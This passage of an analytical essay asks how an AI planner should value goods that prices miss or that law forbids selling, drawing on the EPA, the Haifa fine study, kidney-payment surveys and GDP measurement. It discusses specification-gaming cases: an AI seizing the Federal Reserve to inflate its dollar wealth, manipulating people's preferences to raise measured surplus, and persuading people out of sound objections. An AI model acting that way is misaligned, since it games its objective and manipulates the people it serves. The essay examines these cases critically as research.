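In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency said it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles (PM2.5) until it was "confident enough in the modeling" (EPA, 2026). The agency had long estimated how many deaths and illnesses cleaner air would prevent and multiplied them by figures such as the value of a statistical life. It announced the new policy in an analysis of new limits for gas-fired turbines, and said it would still report changes in emissions.

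One reason the agency gave was that single estimates had given the public a false sense of precision. It often used one national value for each ton of pollution, although a ton released near a city does more harm than a ton released in a desert. It also argued that the effects of pollution become less certain as the air gets cleaner, particularly where the air already meets national standards. According to an NPR report published by GBH, the agency's press secretary said it was still considering health, just not giving it a dollar value.

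Hubbell has a stake in the old method because he once led the team that built the agency's software for estimating these benefits, but his and Krupnick's reply is detailed. They point out that the agency had published ranges and alternative assumptions for decades, and that scientific panels had repeatedly reviewed them. They add that national standards are policy decisions, and that most evidence suggests some harm below them. They also object that the agency treated the costs to industry much less sceptically than the benefits. The agency's turbine analysis has only a few lines on the uncertainty in those costs and still reports them in dollars.

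The turbine rule is small, but its figures illustrate the effect of the change. EPA estimates net savings of 34 to 87 million dollars at a discount rate of 3%, and 6 to 27.5 million at 7%. The savings come mostly from turbines that burn less fuel but emit more nitrogen oxides, which help to form ozone and fine particles. The analysis counts 30 years of fuel savings for each turbine, but counts the running costs of pollution controls only until 2032. It estimates that total emissions of nitrogen oxides over that period could fall by 765 tons or rise by 220, but the dollar total leaves out the health effects in both cases.

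A larger rule shows why uncertainty is a weak reason for leaving a value out. Robinson's *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* uses the example of the stricter standard for fine particles that the agency adopted in 2024. The agency expected that in 2032 the standard would cost about 590 million dollars, prevent at least 2,000 deaths and bring benefits of over 22 billion dollars. Its press release gave only the upper estimates of 4,500 deaths and 46 billion dollars, which lends some support to the complaint about false confidence. But even the lower estimate of benefits is 37 times the cost. If preventing 2,000 deaths were the only benefit, the standard would cost 295,000 dollars per death prevented. A planner that rejected it would be implicitly valuing a statistical life at less than that, which is about a forty-eighth of the official 14.2 million dollars.

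Criticism of the national average per ton is more justified, because the average can be badly wrong for a single turbine, and the agency would be right to replace it with local estimates. But over many rules an average will be too high for some places and too low for others, whereas a value of zero is too low wherever pollution does harm.

Whether the change affects decisions depends on how officials use the analysis. Jeffrey Holmstead, who ran the agency's air office under George W. Bush, told NPR that the agency must consider costs and benefits but that no law requires a particular method. Officials could weigh the health effects without adding them up, as they already do for some toxic pollutants. The environmental lawyer Richard Revesz replied that benefits without a dollar figure are easier to ignore. Officials will also struggle to weigh health effects if they have only tons of emissions,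 which don't show how many people will breathe the pollution. Robinson expects the supposedly temporary change to last, since the agency has lost many of the staff who could develop better methods.

Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, a November 2026 analysis that Hubbell helped write, estimates that extra air pollution from repealing standards for light vehicles and power plants will cause about $780 billion in lost benefits, on top of the climate benefits already lost.

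### Limits instead of prices

If every estimate is this contestable, a planner might do better to protect some things with fixed limits. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make this case for AI in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They argue that an advanced AI developed to serve endless economic growth could pursue growth even when this harms people. They would replace maximising with *satisficing*, defined as meeting several thresholds at once without pushing any one goal to the extreme. A surplus in one area can't make up for a shortfall in another.

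O'Neill and colleagues take their thresholds from the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut". Its inner ring marks the minimum people need of things such as health, education and energy. Its outer ring marks how much pressure the planet can take, for example from carbon emissions or water use. An AI would aim to get everyone between the two rings. To keep the AI itself within these limits, they suggest capping resources, such as the energy data centres may use, alongside Pigou's taxes. They also think that very capable AI might one day let societies allocate resources by need instead of by price, with citizens voting on the options.

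The standard reply in economics is that a limit implies a price, by the same Lagrange method that gave the council's labour a shadow price. Suppose a city caps the depot's emissions at 100 tons a year, and allowing one more ton would add 20,000 dollars of surplus. At the cap, the city is giving up 20,000 dollars to avoid a ton. If companies could trade permits under the cap, a one-ton permit would sell for about that much. If 100 tons cause one death, the cap implies that preventing a death is worth 2 million dollars, though the council may never have discussed the value of a life.

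These implied prices matter when a planner has several limits. Suppose the city's road safety rules cost 20 million dollars for each death they prevent. If the city relaxed those rules enough to save 20 million dollars and spent the money on tightening the emissions cap, it could prevent about ten deaths for each extra death on the roads. A planner who sets each limit separately can miss such differences, which are easy to find with a common price.

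This reply doesn't show that limits are a mistake. A price calculated from a cap follows from the decision to set the cap, so nobody has to ask what a household would pay for a stable climate before protecting it. Limits are also safer when harm rises steeply beyond some point. If a lake can absorb 100 tons of waste a year but dies at 110, a tax set slightly too low could kill it, while a cap at 100 would be safe even if nobody knew what the lake was worth. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that when costs are uncertain, limits work better than taxes if damage rises steeply in this way, and taxes work better if it doesn't. A fixed limit seems poorly suited to fine particles, because most evidence suggests that their harm rises steadily from low levels, with no safe threshold.

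Satisficing is harder when a planner can't meet every threshold. O'Neill and colleagues report that humanity has crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries and that billions of people can't meet their essential needs, so every plan available now will miss at least one threshold. To choose between a plan that brings electricity to a million homes and one that brings a river back within its limit, the planner has to judge how much each shortfall matters. The thresholds don't settle that, but the planner could rely on a vote or a priority rule instead of a market.

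## What should happen to goods a society refuses to sell?

Votes have no legal price because the law forbids selling them, even though a market in votes would be easy to run. They differ in this from clean air, which has no price because a market in it would be hard to run. Selling a vote is a *blocked exchange*, a sale that law or custom forbids even between willing parties. A planner that treated votes like any other good without a market would estimate what a vote would sell for and use that figure, although the purpose of the ban is to stop money from deciding the outcome.

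### Forbidden, or impossible to buy

Some bans follow from ordinary economics. Suppose a town of 10,000 voters holds a referendum on a night-time depot. Approval is worth 1 million dollars to the company proposing it but would cost residents 300 dollars each, or 3 million in total. A single vote almost never decides the result, so many residents might sell theirs for 20 dollars. The company could then win by buying 5,001 votes for about 100,000 dollars. Every sale is voluntary, yet total surplus falls by 2 million dollars. Paid verdicts have the same problem, because the defendant and the juror gain while everyone who relies on the courts loses. A planner that maximised surplus could work out both bans for itself.

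An optimiser could not safely derive a ban on selling people from market bids because, as the dispute over Posner's first assignment of rights showed, the bids may favour whoever already owns a person's labour. Kidneys raise another difficulty, since a kidney works equally well whether or not the recipient paid for it. A ban on paying donors therefore needs a reason other than the quality of the organ.

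A society doesn't need to ban the sale of friendship, because paying people doesn't make them friends. If a lonely person paid three colleagues 50 dollars each to come to the cinema, they would have company, but not colleagues who wanted to come. Firms can charge for the film and the taxi home, so they have a reason to improve those, but they have much less reason to help people make friends. If an evening out is worth 60 dollars to someone, and 40 of that comes from being with friends, a planner can learn little from the 15-dollar ticket price about what made the evening good.

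The planner could estimate the value of company from what people spend to see each other, such as an 80-dollar train fare. But someone with no friends to visit spends nothing, so this method would value company least for the people who may need it most. The planner could still provide meeting halls or free evenings if it had another reason to think company matters.

### Four objections to selling

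The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in 1983 that different goods should be distributed by different standards. Medical care, for example, should go to the sick, and public office to the qualified. Walzer accepts that rich people may own more yachts, but objects if their money also buys political power or safety from danger. One example is the American draft of 1863, which let a man avoid service by paying 300 dollars.

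An optimiser that accepted Walzer's view would keep a list of goods that can't be allocated by bids, and would allocate each by its own standard. This would limit the power of wealth without making incomes equal. However, Walzer takes the standards from a society's shared understandings, and people often disagree about what the standards should be. Americans disagree about how far medical care should depend on ability to pay. In a caste society, people might agree on a standard that is unjust. The optimiser would have to decide whose understanding to follow, and when to reject a shared one.

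The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1993 that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. For example, we use a drill, love a child and respect a colleague. In her view, treating something as a commodity means valuing it merely for use, so selling children would be wrong even if every child went to a good home. To act on this view, an optimiser would need rules about how to treat children that no price could override. Setting a very high price wouldn't be enough, because an optimiser that valued a child at 100 million dollars would approve a sale at 101 million.

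People can pay for something and still value it in other ways. Nurses take wages and care about their patients, and a family may love a dog that cost 900 dollars. So to show that a particular market is wrong, Anderson's argument needs evidence about how that market affects people's attitudes.

Michael Sandel argues that buying and selling can corrupt a good by damaging the attitudes that make it worth having. If a school pays children for each book they finish, they may read more but come to think of reading as a chore. An optimiser would therefore have to predict whether putting a price on a good will change it. Researchers can test that prediction, but they can't judge whether the change is a corruption without some view of what the good is for. If the children read more books but enjoy them less, somebody has to decide whether the scheme was a success.

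In a 2010 book, Debra Satz focuses more on the people who trade. Satz considers a market objectionable if the participants are desperate or badly informed, or if it causes extreme harm to them or to people's standing as equals. Selling a kidney isn't wrong in itself, but many sellers may be in debt and not understand the operation. A market can also hurt people who never sell. Once a kidney is worth 30,000 dollars, a lender can ask for one as security, and a borrower who refuses may no longer get a loan.

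An optimiser would probably find this the easiest of the four views to apply, because it can measure debts and injuries. It might find that better information or higher incomes would be more effective than a ban. But measurement can't settle how desperate a seller must be before their consent stops counting, and the optimiser would still need to know that.

### A fine for late parents

The best-known evidence that a price can change how people behave towards one another comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pickups there for 20 weeks in 1998. At the start of week 5, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about 2.70 dollars) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. They dropped it at the start of week 17. The other four never had a fine.

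| Average late pickups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that they can't distinguish between them with their data. The first is that the fine gave parents information. The contract didn't mention late pickups, so parents may have worried that a centre would eventually expel their child. The fine led them to think that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and they still believed this after the fine ended.

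The second explanation is that the fine changed the norm. Parents may have seen the teacher who stayed late as doing them a favour they shouldn't abuse. Once there was a fine, they could think of the extra time as a service and buy as much as they liked. In a related experiment, people offered a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer in an IQ test did worse than people offered nothing per answer.

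Only the norms explanation supports Sandel. If the information explanation is right, the fine didn't damage any norm, and a bigger fine or a clear threat of expulsion might have worked. But either explanation is a problem for a planner that uses prices to find out what people want. Parents were late about 8 times a week when lateness was free and 16 times when it cost 10 shekels, so no ordinary demand curve fits both figures. A planner that first looked in week 10 might mistake the late pickups for evidence of a popular service.

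The economist Ariel Rubinstein, in a passage that Econlib quoted in 2005, complained that nobody had checked the records of the study's research assistants and that he couldn't get permission to talk to the teachers. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) then reported a repeat of the experiment in ten centres, with some changes that Rubinstein had suggested and records for each family. Lateness rose again in the six centres with a fine, and rose further when the fine ended. The increase was larger among families that had often been late before, so the fine may have mainly affected parents who already found it hard to be on time.

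Late pickups fell, however, when the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in 2013. *La construction d’une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports a drop from about 159 a month to 96. The town had first consulted parents and explained how lateness affected the staff. It based the fine on the parents' income and the length of the delay, and could exclude a child as a last resort. All the centres introduced the fine together, leaving none for comparison, so something else may have caused part of the fall. Lateness was also rarer to begin with, at about 0.6% of pickups compared with roughly 5% in Haifa.

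In 2020 online surveys that described a day-care centre like those in Haifa, respondents said a fine would make them late less often and they would go back to their old habits once the fine ended. This is weaker evidence than a field experiment, since people may not know how they would behave.

Guilt alone doesn't easily explain the Haifa result. In the model from *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026), a fine can ease people's guilt because the money goes back to those they harm, but the relief is worth only a fraction of the fine. At 40%, a 10-shekel fine costs a parent 10 shekels and relieves only 4 shekels' worth of guilt, so lateness should fall. The paper also describes a rival model in which compensating the victims eases some parents' guilt enough that they arrive later, but in Haifa the money went to the owner, and the teacher who stayed behind got nothing extra.

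The effect of a payment seems to depend on what people already think of it. *Social Norms Offer Explanation for Inconsistent Effects of Incentives on Prosocial Behavior* (2021) compared blood donation in 28 European countries and found that incentives were associated with more donation where norms were more favourable to incentives. A planner therefore can't assume that a price will help, or that it will corrupt. It has to learn the local norms first, and the price may then change them.

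### Trade-offs people refuse to consider

People may object to a planner merely for calculating a trade-off. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) asked 228 people to judge a hospital director. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old or on other things, such as equipment and doctors' salaries. In the other, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only available liver.

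The study measured outrage on a seven-point scale. When the choice was between the boy and the money, Robert caused the least outrage, 1.51, if he quickly decided to save the boy. After long thought, the same decision scored 3.43, and spending the money elsewhere scored 5.71. When the choice was between two boys, however, a slow decision caused less outrage on average (3.18) than a quick one (4.37).

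An optimiser normally compares all its options, so it might offend people by estimating what a verdict was worth, even if it never sold one. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that some commitments rule out even making the comparison. A parent who puts a price on their child, for example, has already failed as a parent. This is close to Anderson's view, although the experiment shows only that people react this way, not that they are right to.

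People don't all have the same taboos. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked 127 students from campus political groups about five ordinary purchases, such as a house, and nine that the researchers classed as taboo, including votes, adoption rights and a substitute to serve one's jail sentence. Average outrage was 2.68 for the ordinary purchases and 4.48 for the taboo ones. Libertarians hardly objected to any of them, while socialists disliked even some ordinary purchases, though these groups had only 12 and 14 members. Liberals and conservatives were also more willing to join a campaign against auctioning babies if they were asked after reading about the taboo trades (about 5.6 out of 7) rather than before (4.4).

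Outrage can also depend on wording. In *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) reports that people often accept such trade-offs once someone presents them as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred things. Robert could say that the million dollars would buy equipment to save other children, which might describe a hospital budget more accurately. But a persuasive AI could use the same technique to talk people out of a sound objection, so less outrage doesn't always mean that a trade-off has become more acceptable.

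### Would more transplants change people's minds?

Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019), in *Paying for Kidneys?*, asked whether people would give up a ban on paying for kidneys if enough people died because of it. At the time, about 95,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney, several thousand died each year for lack of a donor, and every country except Iran banned payment.

Each of 2,666 American residents considered one of eight systems for paying donors. The donor would get $30,000 or $100,000, either in cash or in a form such as tax credits, and either the patient or a public agency would pay. Respondents then compared that system with the existing ban under five assumptions about supply, ranging from no extra transplants to enough to meet yearly demand.

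If payment led to no extra transplants, 57% supported it, and this rose to about 70% if payment would meet all the demand. But most people didn't change their minds, with 46% always supporting payment and 21% always opposing it. Only 18% switched from opposition to support as the number of transplants rose.

Support was about 15 percentage points lower if the patient had to pay. The researchers estimated that transplants would have to rise by about 57 percentage points to make up for this. The size of the payment, and whether it was in cash, made no clear difference to support.

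This fits Walzer's view better than Anderson's or Sandel's. If a public agency pays and doctors allocate kidneys by medical criteria, the donor still receives money, but patients' wealth no longer determines who gets a transplant. Most respondents seem to have cared more about keeping wealth out of the allocation than about whether donors were paid. The 21% who always refused may have had objections more like Anderson's, and respondents did express more moral concern about cash than about other rewards.

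Elias and colleagues also tested whether people would act on their opinions. They offered respondents an extra dollar to authorise a one-dollar gift to a foundation that favours compensating donors. About 21% of the firm opponents agreed, compared with 43% of the others. Most of the firm opponents therefore gave up a dollar, but so did most of the others. The test can't show whether anyone would give up $1,000.

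People's answers also depend on what they are asked. Caplan's *Tetlock and Taboo* describes earlier research in which 90% of people opposed markets in organs and adoption. Attitudes may have changed since then, and "a market in organs" may suggest rich patients buying from poor donors. A planner that asked only about a market might never learn that most people would accept a public scheme.

### If you can give it away, can you sell it?

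In *Markets without Symbolic Limits*, Brennan and Jaworski (2015) reject the argument that a sale is wrong because of what it expresses. They argue that the meaning of money is a convention, since cash is a normal wedding gift in some cultures and a rude one in others. On their view, if people die because their society regards paying a kidney donor as disrespectful, that society has a good reason to change the convention. Brennan and Jaworski also defend the general principle that if you may do something for free, you may do it for money.

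They accept regulation that protects third parties or prevents unjust exploitation, according to a review of their later book, *Markets without Limits*, in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. Much of Satz's argument is therefore compatible with theirs. For example, a single kidney sale might be permissible even if a market in which lenders demand kidneys as security needs strict rules.

Verdicts seem to be a counterexample to the principle, since a juror may acquit for free but not for 10,000 dollars. Brennan and Jaworski could reply that a juror may never acquit for a reason unrelated to the case, such as money or friendship. That seems right, but it means a planner can't use the principle alone to decide what it may sell. The planner first has to know what people may do for free, and for what reasons.

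Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, grants that the symbols are conventional and that the benefits of markets can matter more, but argues that some critics object to the attitude buyers and sellers take towards the good, not to what the sale symbolises. On this view, a parent who treats a child as an asset does something wrong even in a culture where selling children is a sign of affection. Jonker discusses a related claim by the philosopher Booth, that anyone who accepts a market price for a good, whatever their culture, has accepted that the good can be compared in that way.

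If the only objection to paying for kidneys is that it looks disrespectful, Brennan and Jaworski seem to have the better argument, because preventing thousands of deaths matters more than avoiding an insult. But a planner that took their advice would have to estimate how much harm each taboo does and what people would lose without it. The Haifa study gives a reason to be careful, since lateness stayed high for at least four weeks after the fine ended.

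### Offence as one more want

Robin Hanson counts offence among people's wants, so anyone disgusted by a sale can in effect bid against it. In *Efficient Isn’t Moral*, he also argues that limits on contracts can distort prices, and he would rather enforce more kinds of deals than adjust efficiency to rule some out.

Bidding gives little protection to people who are poor or few. Suppose a road across the old cemetery would save the delivery company 50,000 dollars, and 200 descendants of the dead would each pay 100 dollars to stop it. Their bids total 20,000 dollars, so the road goes ahead. If they were ten times richer and felt the same, they might offer 200,000 dollars and stop it. If only 20 of these richer descendants were left, they would offer 20,000 dollars and the road would go ahead.

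The planner could instead ask the descendants what compensation they would accept. But someone who considers the graves sacred may refuse any amount, and if the planner counted this as an infinite loss, one person could block every road. To prevent this, the planner would have to limit how much a refusal counts, and it can't get that limit from the descendants' answers.

Counting offence can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a couple from different religions would pay 50,000 dollars for the right to marry, and 10 million people would each pay one cent to prevent it. The opponents would outbid the couple two to one. A reader of Hanson's post, drawing on the economist David Friedman, replied that people usually care far more about their own private lives than others care about interfering. Each opponent in this example does care far less than the couple, but there are so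 many opponents that they win anyway.

Caplan put two more extreme cases to Hanson in a 2009 debate, which he described on Econlib. In the first, six trillion Nazis would each pay 1 dollar for the Holocaust to happen, and six million Jews would each pay 100,000 dollars to prevent it. The Nazis' bids exceed the victims' by 5.4 trillion dollars, so genocide is the efficient outcome. In the second, a slave trader owns 10,000 penniless orphans, and a millionaire cannibal wants to buy them. Selling them to the cannibal is efficient because the orphans have no money to bid.

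In the comments, Friedman pointed out that a dollar means less to a millionaire than to an orphan. Distributional weights would therefore help the orphans, but they wouldn't change the first example if everyone in it were equally rich. Another reader added 24 trillion bystanders who would each pay 25 cents to stop the killing, which is enough to reverse the result. As Hanson expects, the bystanders' offence changes the outcome, but whether the victims are spared then depends on how many strangers care about them.

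Other readers argued that people own their own lives, so the killers would have to buy the victims' consent. That gives the correct answer, but only because it assigns the victims a right to their lives before any bidding starts. Caplan answered that Hanson's method accepts any status quo as a starting point, including one in which the victims have no rights.

Hanson replied that Caplan had misrepresented his position. He said that he relies on gains and losses evening out over many decisions, and doesn't claim that efficiency matches moral intuitions in each case. That defence doesn't work for genocide, because later decisions can't compensate the people killed.

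### Follow the ban, price the offence or ignore both

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) follows the economist Steven Cheung in treating customs as a market without explicit prices. On this view, a child who smiles and gets a sweet has made a trade, and people rely on custom when a formal contract would cost too much. Chai proposes building AI systems from parts that compete for computing resources, so that bad behaviour puts the part responsible at a disadvantage, much as rudeness does to a person in ordinary life.

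This could explain the Haifa result if guilt had been deterring parents as much as a 15-shekel fine would, and the actual fine replaced that guilt with a charge of 10. But it describes the ban on selling people poorly, because a price lets anyone who can afford it go ahead, while the ban is meant to stop everyone. Chai also leaves human designers to decide which parts the system has and how those parts can limit one another, so the designers would still have to decide which acts should be expensive.

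*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences record too little of what people value. The same choice might come from a lasting value, an impulse, an addiction or social pressure, and a preference ranking doesn't include the person's reasons. When communities disagree about free speech, for example, a system that records only preferences treats their arguments like a difference in taste.

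The kidney survey shows why a planner might need to know people's reasons. Two people might each bid 50 dollars to prevent payments to kidney donors. If one fears that rich patients will outbid poor ones, a public payer would resolve that concern, but it wouldn't satisfy the other if they think that nobody should ever be paid for part of their body. In Elias and colleagues' data, the design of the system, the number of transplants and respondents' backgrounds explained only 5% of the variation in support. Adding respondents' moral judgements raised this to 30%.

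Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to represent values together with the reasons and social norms behind them, which could help a planner find the public scheme. They acknowledge that such models are still mostly theoretical. Someone would also have to decide what counts as a value, and what to do when people with good reasons still disagree.

A planner that has to act now has three options. Suppose it runs a health service in a country that bans paying donors. Paying them would create a surplus of 100 million dollars a year, before counting anyone's offence. Ten million opponents would each pay 12 dollars a year to keep the ban.

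| What the planner does | Calculation (millions of dollars) | Does it pay donors? |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the ban | None | No |
| Prices the offence | 100 − 120 = −20 | No |
| Ignores the ban and the offence | 100 | Yes |

If the opponents of paying donors lost half their money and their bids to prevent it fell to 6 dollars, a planner that measures offence by those bids would start paying donors, even though nobody had changed their mind about whether doing so was right.

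Each option needs a value judgement. Ignoring offence implies that a trade between two willing people is nobody else's business, which seems right for the couple who want to marry but hasty for the graves. Pricing offence gives a moral objection more weight if the objector is rich. Following the ban means accepting that lawmakers banned the right things, or at least that the planner shouldn't overrule them.

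Lawmakers have often been wrong about what to allow and what to ban. American law allowed rich men to buy their way out of the draft in 1863, and some states banned marriage between people of different races until 1967. Laws also differ between countries, so in 2019 a planner that followed local law would have paid kidney donors in Iran and refused to in the United States. A law also may not cover a trade that nobody had thought of when it was written.

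Even so, following existing bans is probably the best default for an AI planner, and Krier's bargaining agents would also have to obey some legal limits that nobody can pay to avoid. Voters can campaign to change a law, but they would find it much harder to challenge a planner's private estimate of what their objections are worth. A planner that follows bans for this reason defers to law instead of prices, because its designers have decided that lawmakers should have the final say.

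## What happens when the optimiser is large enough to change prices?

A planner can obey every ban and still change the prices it relies on, which no ordinary shopper can do. When a family buys a loaf, the price of bread stays the same. But if an AI ran every bakery in the country and doubled the supply, the old price would be a poor measure of what the extra loaves were worth. A powerful enough optimiser could also change how much money people have, what they want and what a dollar will buy.

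### A price is the value of one more

Suppose a planner runs nearly all of a city's swimming pools. When the city has q thousand places a day, they all sell at a price of

p = 10 − q

dollars. With 5,000 places, the price is 5 dollars. A small private pool that opens ten more places can value them at 50 dollars, which is almost exactly right. Swimmers would pay 49.95 dollars for them, because the price falls by a cent along the way.

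If the planner adds 3,000 places, the price falls from 5 dollars to 2. Swimmers would pay 10,500 dollars a day for the new places, which we get by adding up the price of each place as the price falls. Valuing every new place at the old price gives 15,000 dollars, which is too high, and using the new price gives 6,000, which is too low. The table assumes that each place costs 1 dollar to run.

| Places a day | Price | Ticket sales | Most that swimmers would pay | Profit | Surplus |
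|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | $5.50 | $24,750 | $34,875 | $20,250 | $30,375 |
| 5,000 | $5 | $25,000 | $37,500 | $20,000 | $32,500 |
| 8,000 | $2 | $16,000 | $48,000 | $8,000 | $40,000 |
| 9,000 | $1 | $9,000 | $49,500 | $0 | $40,500 |

Expanding from 5,000 places to 8,000 cuts ticket revenue by 36% but raises surplus by 7,500 dollars a day. A planner that maximised the market value of output would not expand, and if it already had 8,000 places, it would close 3,000 of them.

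A planner that maximised profit would stop at 4,500 places, half the number that maximises surplus. If many small pools served the city, each would take the price as given, and they would keep adding places until the price fell to 1 dollar. The instruction to maximise profit therefore gives a good result when small pools follow it, but a bad one when a single planner controls the supply.

A planner that maximises surplus avoids this mistake, but it needs the whole demand curve, and the market shows only one point on it. If the city has never sold a swim for 2 dollars, nobody knows how many people would come at that price. The further a plan moves from current prices, the more the planner has to estimate.

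### New goods can slow measured growth

Adding up a whole economy is harder than adding up pools, because some goods become plentiful and others appear for the first time. Economists usually do it with real GDP, or GDP corrected for inflation. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that real GDP could be a very poor guide to which AI future is better.

If we ignore saving, government and trade, growth in real GDP is

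g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + …,

where σ₁ is the share of spending that goes on the first good and g₁ is the growth rate of its quantity. In Trammell's main example, an economy makes only food, and makes 5% more of it each year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the number of performances eventually grows by 1% a year. People can enjoy only so much food, so food becomes cheap and quartets take up more and more of their spending. When quartets account for 80% of it, growth is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8%. In the long run it falls to 1%.

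People in this economy have just as much food as they would have had without quartets, and they have music too. But an AI told to maximise GDP growth would have a reason to prevent anyone from inventing the quartet.

Measured GDP also depends on the order of events. If the quartets later disappear, people are left with only food, in the same quantity as if there had never been any quartets. But measured GDP is lower than it would have been without them, because it grew more slowly while they lasted and then fell when they disappeared.

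Trammell extends the example to a long list of possible goods whose quantities grow by 5%, 2.5%, 1.67% and so on. If people invent the first n of them, long-run growth is 5/n per cent. Growth is therefore 5% with one good and 1% with five, though people with all five goods are better off.

Real inventions need not come in this order, and some recent ones, such as semiconductors, have grown very quickly. But Trammell gives two reasons why greater variety could slow measured growth. Researchers have to divide their time among more products, and firms make new products in small numbers while they are still expensive. For example, anyone can open unlimited free digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, so readers now spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

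Trammell argues that a planner choosing between two technologies can't assume that the one with faster GDP growth will lead to a better future, even if every market is competitive. He still accepts that people in countries with higher GDP usually live better, and that GDP and prosperity have risen together over the long run.

Some faults in GDP are easier to correct, since statisticians could in principle add the value of home cooking or free software. But the quartet problem would disappear only if everybody had the same tastes and divided their budget in the same way whether rich or poor. In reality, a starving person spends a much larger share of their budget on food than a billionaire does.

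Because people buy different things, choosing a price index also means choosing how much weight each household gets. If a poor household spends 80 of its 100 dollars on food and a rich one spends 90 of its 900, food makes up 17% of their total spending. If the price of food then doubles, an index based on total spending rises by 17%, while one that averages the two households' cost increases, 80% and 10%, rises by 45%. Economists call the first kind of index plutocratic and the second democratic. A planner told to maximise real income has to use one of these or something in between, and prices can't determine which.

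### Who has the money after automation?

A market gives more weight to wealthier people, and a large optimiser can change who is wealthy. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) gives an example in which AI takes over some of the tasks that people used to do. Total output rises by about 5% and wages fall by about 11%. Workers' share of income falls from 65% to 55%, and the owners of firms receive about a third more than before. The numbers are illustrative, and the example holds the amount of AI capacity fixed.

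Suppose workers want a rail yard to become a park, owners want it to become a depot, and each group would pay 1% of its income to get its way. The workers outbid the owners if they receive more than half of all income. If their share fell to 40%, the owners would win, even though nobody's preferences had changed. A planner that decided how fast to automate would change these shares, and so would also be deciding who wins its later auctions.

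Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop this worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies have served human wants partly because they need human workers, who then spend their wages. If AI gradually replaces that labour, ordinary people could lose their influence over what the economy produces, even if no AI tries to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar changes in politics and culture, and think each could make the others worse. For example, a government that depends less on taxes from workers has less reason to listen to them.

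Economists have offered several reasons for doubt. Tyler Cowen replied in 2025 that humans were never really in control of their societies, and that AI may be so cheap to copy that its ownership remains widespread. Noah Smith argued in 2024 that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, as long as computing power was limited.

Smith's argument that people would keep their wages holds only while computing power is scarce. Suppose an hour of computing could produce either 100 dollars' worth of drug research or 40 dollars' worth of bookkeeping, and a person produces 20 dollars' worth of bookkeeping an hour. Using the computer for bookkeeping would sacrifice 100 dollars' worth of research to save two hours of human work, so a firm hires people to do it. But if computing became so plentiful that another hour cost only 10 dollars, the firm would pay a person no more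 than 5 dollars an hour for the same work.

*AI could cause a drop in GDP even if markets are competitive*, a 2025 post by Casey Barkan, presents a model in which automation lowers wages and GDP falls until machines do all the work. GDP then recovers and eventually passes its old level. Barkan warns that lower tax revenue during the decline could destabilise governments and undermine a universal basic income.

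If most people live on dividends or public payments, somebody's decision about shares or taxes determines how much their bids count. Smith may be right about jobs for many years, and Cowen may be right about ownership, but neither reply is a reason for a planner to give future prices the same authority as today's.

### Changing what people want

An optimiser can also raise willingness to pay by changing people's preferences. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that producers create many of the wants they satisfy, through advertising and by encouraging people to keep up with their neighbours. He called this the *dependence effect*. He thought that if people want a bigger car only because car makers persuaded them to, making more big cars isn't obviously urgent.

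Hayek argued in 1961 that a want can be important even if producers helped create it. Nearly all wants beyond the most basic ones come from living among other people. Nobody would want literature if no one had ever written any, but that doesn't make literature unimportant. Hayek also denied that any one producer can determine what people want, because each is only one influence among many and customers can choose between competing offers.

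Hayek's first point seems right, since where a want comes from doesn't determine its worth. His second point depends on producers being small. A single AI system that advised a whole city on what to buy, watch and vote for might influence people's wants far more than any car maker could.

Suppose the planner can spend 100,000 dollars a year on personal messages that persuade the depot's neighbours to mind the noise half as much. The measured harm from the noise falls from 2 million dollars to 1 million, so measured surplus rises by 900,000 dollars after the cost of the messages, even if the neighbours sleep as badly as before.

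If we told the planner to use people's original preferences, it would count the campaign as a waste of 100,000 dollars. But it would also reject music lessons for a child who would pay nothing for them now and will love the piano at twenty. If it used people's later preferences instead, it would approve both the lessons and the campaign.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They point out that a system designed as if preferences never change may still gain by changing them. They compare eight ways to define a system's objective and find that each either allows influence that seems undesirable or makes the system too cautious to be useful. They suggest there may be no straightforward solution. People distinguish good influence from bad, for example by asking whether someone was deceived. A planner could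 use such a test too, but it couldn't have derived that rule about persuasion from prices.

### Changing the money itself

In an old example from discussions of AI safety, an AI is told to maximise its wealth in US dollars. It could start a business, but it would do far better by taking control of the Federal Reserve and issuing itself notes with enormous denominations. Measuring its wealth in barrels of oil might not help, because the AI could set up an oil bank and issue vouchers for far more oil than exists, if its instructions count a voucher as a barrel. Using a basket of goods may fail too, because some goods, such as new paintings by Van Gogh, can no longer be made.

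A planner that scores plans in dollars has a milder version of the problem. If everyone's money and all prices doubled, the ranking of parks and depots would stay the same, but total surplus would double. A planner judged by that total would seem to have made the city twice as well off, even if it had built nothing.

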